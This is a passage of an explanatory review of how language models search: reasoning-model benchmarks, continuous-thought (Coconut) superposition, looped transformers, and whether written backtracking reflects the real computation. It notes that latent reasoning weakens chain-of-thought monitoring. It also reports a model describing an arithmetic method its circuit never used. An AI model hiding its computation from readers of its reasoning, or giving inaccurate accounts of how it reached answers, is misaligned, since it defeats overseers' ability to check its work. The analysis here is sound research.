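Reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, many of which include failed attempts. Lin, Liu and colleagues tested two early open reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on the Game of 24. They compared the models' usual reasoning with their reasoning when the prompt spelled out SEAL's search strategy. They also gave GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, a general request to search.

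| Model | Ordinary chain of thought | Own way of searching | SEAL's strategy in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 24% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | – | 62% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 problems | – | 85% | 95% |

The reasoning models did far better, but their search was wasteful. According to Lin, Liu and colleagues, the models tried one answer after another until they found a correct one. Newell and Simon would have counted this generating and testing as search, though it rules out fewer options at a time than abandoning a bad first equation would. Explicit instructions helped all three models, but DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 17 to 19 out of 20 problems.

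Planning benchmarks are often cited in arguments about whether language models can search. *Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) reviews a series of failures from 2023 onwards. In one experiment from 2025, Shojaee and colleagues put a suitable algorithm in the prompt, but the accuracy of both ordinary and reasoning models still fell to nearly zero once the puzzles became complex enough. These results are historical, since newer models have replaced the ones tested.

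Futuhi and Sturtevant also show that a small transformer can plan reliably if it receives only what it needs for the current step. Their system keeps instructions in an external memory. At each step, the model reads one instruction, writes new ones and specifies which one to read next, so its input stays about the same length however long the plan becomes. It solved more than 99% of problems in Blocksworld and in a puzzle about sorting a stack of pancakes. A version whose memory works as a stack solved the Tower of Hanoi with up to 20 disks, and 20 disks take 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

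The model didn't have to explore in any of these three puzzles. For Blocksworld, it learned to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks. For the Tower of Hanoi, it learned the standard recursive procedure, which never requires undoing a bad choice. The same system can run depth-first search in mazes, but there too the researchers supplied the algorithm. Planning scores may therefore measure how reliably a model can follow a long procedure without losing track of the steps. They are weak evidence about search unless the task makes the model choose between branches that no simple rule can tell apart.

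### A search frontier in one vector

A written token forces a model to commit. If two roads leave a junction, the model has to name one of them, and it can return to the other only by writing more tokens. In 2024, Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which skips this step. The model takes the vector from its last layer and feeds it straight back in as the next input:

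hₜ₊₁ = TF(h₁, …, hₜ)

where TF is the whole transformer. After some number of these continuous thoughts, the model returns to ordinary tokens and gives its answer. A vector of 768 numbers stored at 16 bits each has room for 12,288 bits, compared with about 16 for a token, although a network could not use all of them reliably.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that such a vector can hold an entire search frontier. The model receives a directed graph, a starting node and two possible destinations, and has to decide which destination it can reach. In their construction, the thought after c steps is

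t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × (sum of the vectors u_v for all nodes v in V_c)

V_c is the reachable set, which contains all nodes within c edges of the start, and |V_c| is its size. Each node's vector u_v has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, so the model can add them and still tell them apart. The paper calls such a sum a superposition.

Two layers are enough to compute each thought from the previous one. The first layer copies the start and end nodes of each edge to a marker token that follows the edge in the prompt. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge whose start node it contains and adds that edge's end node. A feed-forward network then removes small amounts of noise and gives all the nodes equal weight.

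Take a graph with the edges R→A, R→B, A→C, B→D and E→F, where the start is R and the possible destinations are D and F.

| Thought | Edges it follows | Nodes in the next thought | Weight of each node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: R | R→A, R→B | R, A, B | 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 |
| First: R, A, B | R→A, R→B, A→C, B→D | R, A, B, C, D | 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 |

After two steps, the model compares the thought with both destinations. The dot product is 0.45 for D and 0 for F, so it answers D. A model that wrote tokens might have gone to A and then C, and would then have had to backtrack before trying B.

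The number of steps depends only on the largest distance in the graph. Zhu and colleagues compare this with the best bound then known for written steps, which was of order n² for n nodes. The depth-first construction that Ma and Sojoudi later analysed takes at most 2n − 2 moves, so the advantage is smaller than that comparison suggests, though it can still be large in a wide, shallow graph. The vector also needs a separate direction for every node, and it keeps every node the search reaches. This is exhaustive breadth-first search, which soon becomes impractical when the options multiply at each step.

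Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model from scratch on three- and four-step questions from ProsQA, a set of artificial logic questions built on graphs. It was almost always right with continuous thoughts. The same model solved about 75% of the questions when it wrote its steps or answered directly, and a 12-layer model that wrote its steps solved 83%. Guessing would give 50%. Because the models that wrote their steps had learned to write only the correct path, without backtracking, the comparison does not show that continuous thought works better than written search.

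The model's attention gives more direct evidence. The table shows the average attention that each thought paid to different edges.

| Edges | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at a node not yet reachable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Start at any reachable node | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Start at a node just reached | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Lie on the correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

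The first three rows fit a search that expands outwards. The last row does not fit plain breadth-first search, which would not favor the correct path before reaching the destination. Zhu and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to favor it because training showed only correct paths. But when they trained another model on nodes drawn at random from the frontier, that model explored in a similar way. Both destinations appear in the prompt before the start node, so the models could be using them to guide the search, perhaps by also working backwards.

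### Shortcuts in continuous thought

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) finds signs of superposition only in models trained from scratch, not in pretrained language models. Interventions on the continuous thoughts of a fine-tuned Coconut model showed that it did not need them to perform well. The correct answer dominated from the first thought to the last. The model had apparently found it in a single forward pass and then copied it from one thought to the next.

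*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the evidence that first suggested a tree search. The first thought gave most of its probability to one node and some to a second and third, which looked like a frontier with several candidates. But the top node was the model's final answer, so the remaining probability could just be uncertainty about an answer the model had already chosen.

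*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) argues that a spread of probability over several nodes does not establish how a model reached its answer. A thought is a real superposition only if it holds competing candidates that turn out to be wrong. Even then, a researcher would have to show that those candidates matter, for example by removing one branch from the vector and checking that the model can no longer reach the destinations beyond that branch.

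Depth may explain why the two kinds of model differ. A two-layer network cannot easily follow a path of three or four edges in one pass, so it has to use the extra steps. A pretrained model with many more layers may be able to solve the same problem before its first thought, in which case training does not push it to spread the work over later steps. Pretraining itself could also matter. Researchers could separate the effects of depth and pretraining by training deep models from scratch, or by giving pretrained ones paths too long for a single pass. Some problems with the method may be fixable. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports that changes to the training scheme reduced Coconut's shortcuts on ProsQA.

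### Models that loop their layers

A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. A loop updates the vectors at every position, whereas continuous thought adds one new vector per step. This design suits Merrill and Sabharwal's method for reachability, in which each repetition of a block doubles the length of the known paths. Like writing out steps, looping also lets a network reuse one evaluation routine.

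Most of this evidence concerns what loops make possible. Futuhi and Sturtevant note that a well-known 2023 construction, which uses a looped transformer to run algorithms such as matrix inversion, has hand-set weights and includes no test of how well they work in practice. The closest trained example is DRC, the recurrent Sokoban network, which extends and compares plans. But its layout matches the grid of the game, so a looped language model might not learn to do the same.

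Loops and continuous thoughts also weaken the safeguard of reading a model's reasoning, because they let the model carry out a long computation without writing any of it as text.

### Whether written backtracking determines the answer

A chain of thought shows only what the model wrote, and the answer may have come from some other process. This is true even when the model writes out a search, naming several options, following them, rejecting some and choosing one. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added two numbers, it described carrying the 1, which its circuit never did.

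A model with 45 million parameters that wrote only the plan solved 90.3% of Sokoban puzzles, and one of the same size that wrote a search first solved 92.5%, so most of these puzzles evidently don't require a written search. When the second model writes a search and then a correct plan, the search may have produced the plan, or the model may have been able to find it without the search. The fine-tuned Coconut models show that intermediate steps can look like exploration after the model already has the answer.

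In Countdown, the written search is more closely linked to the answer, because an answer counts only if its sequence of operations appears in that search. Later steps also use numbers that earlier steps calculated. The written search can therefore be real even though the text does not show why the model tried one operation before another. The model makes that choice within forward passes, and could use a learned rule, a rough estimate or a small internal search.

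Experiments on the text could separate these cases, much as activation patching does for vectors. Researchers could stop a model halfway through its reasoning and ask for an answer. If the model were already as accurate as at the end, the later backtracking would have contributed little. Researchers could also delete the lines that record a failed branch. A model that relies on this record should sometimes try the branch again, while one that had settled on its answer earlier should continue as before. They could also change the result of a rejected branch so that it appears to succeed, and see whether the model takes it.

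Whether a model needs its written search probably depends on how hard the problem is. If it can solve the problem in one forward pass, the written search may be optional, though reinforcement learning may still encourage it because checking an answer occasionally catches a mistake. If the problem requires more serial steps than the model's layers allow, the tokens must carry part of the computation. Their role may still differ from what the text suggests, since a sentence about giving up on one branch could also help the model keep track of something else.
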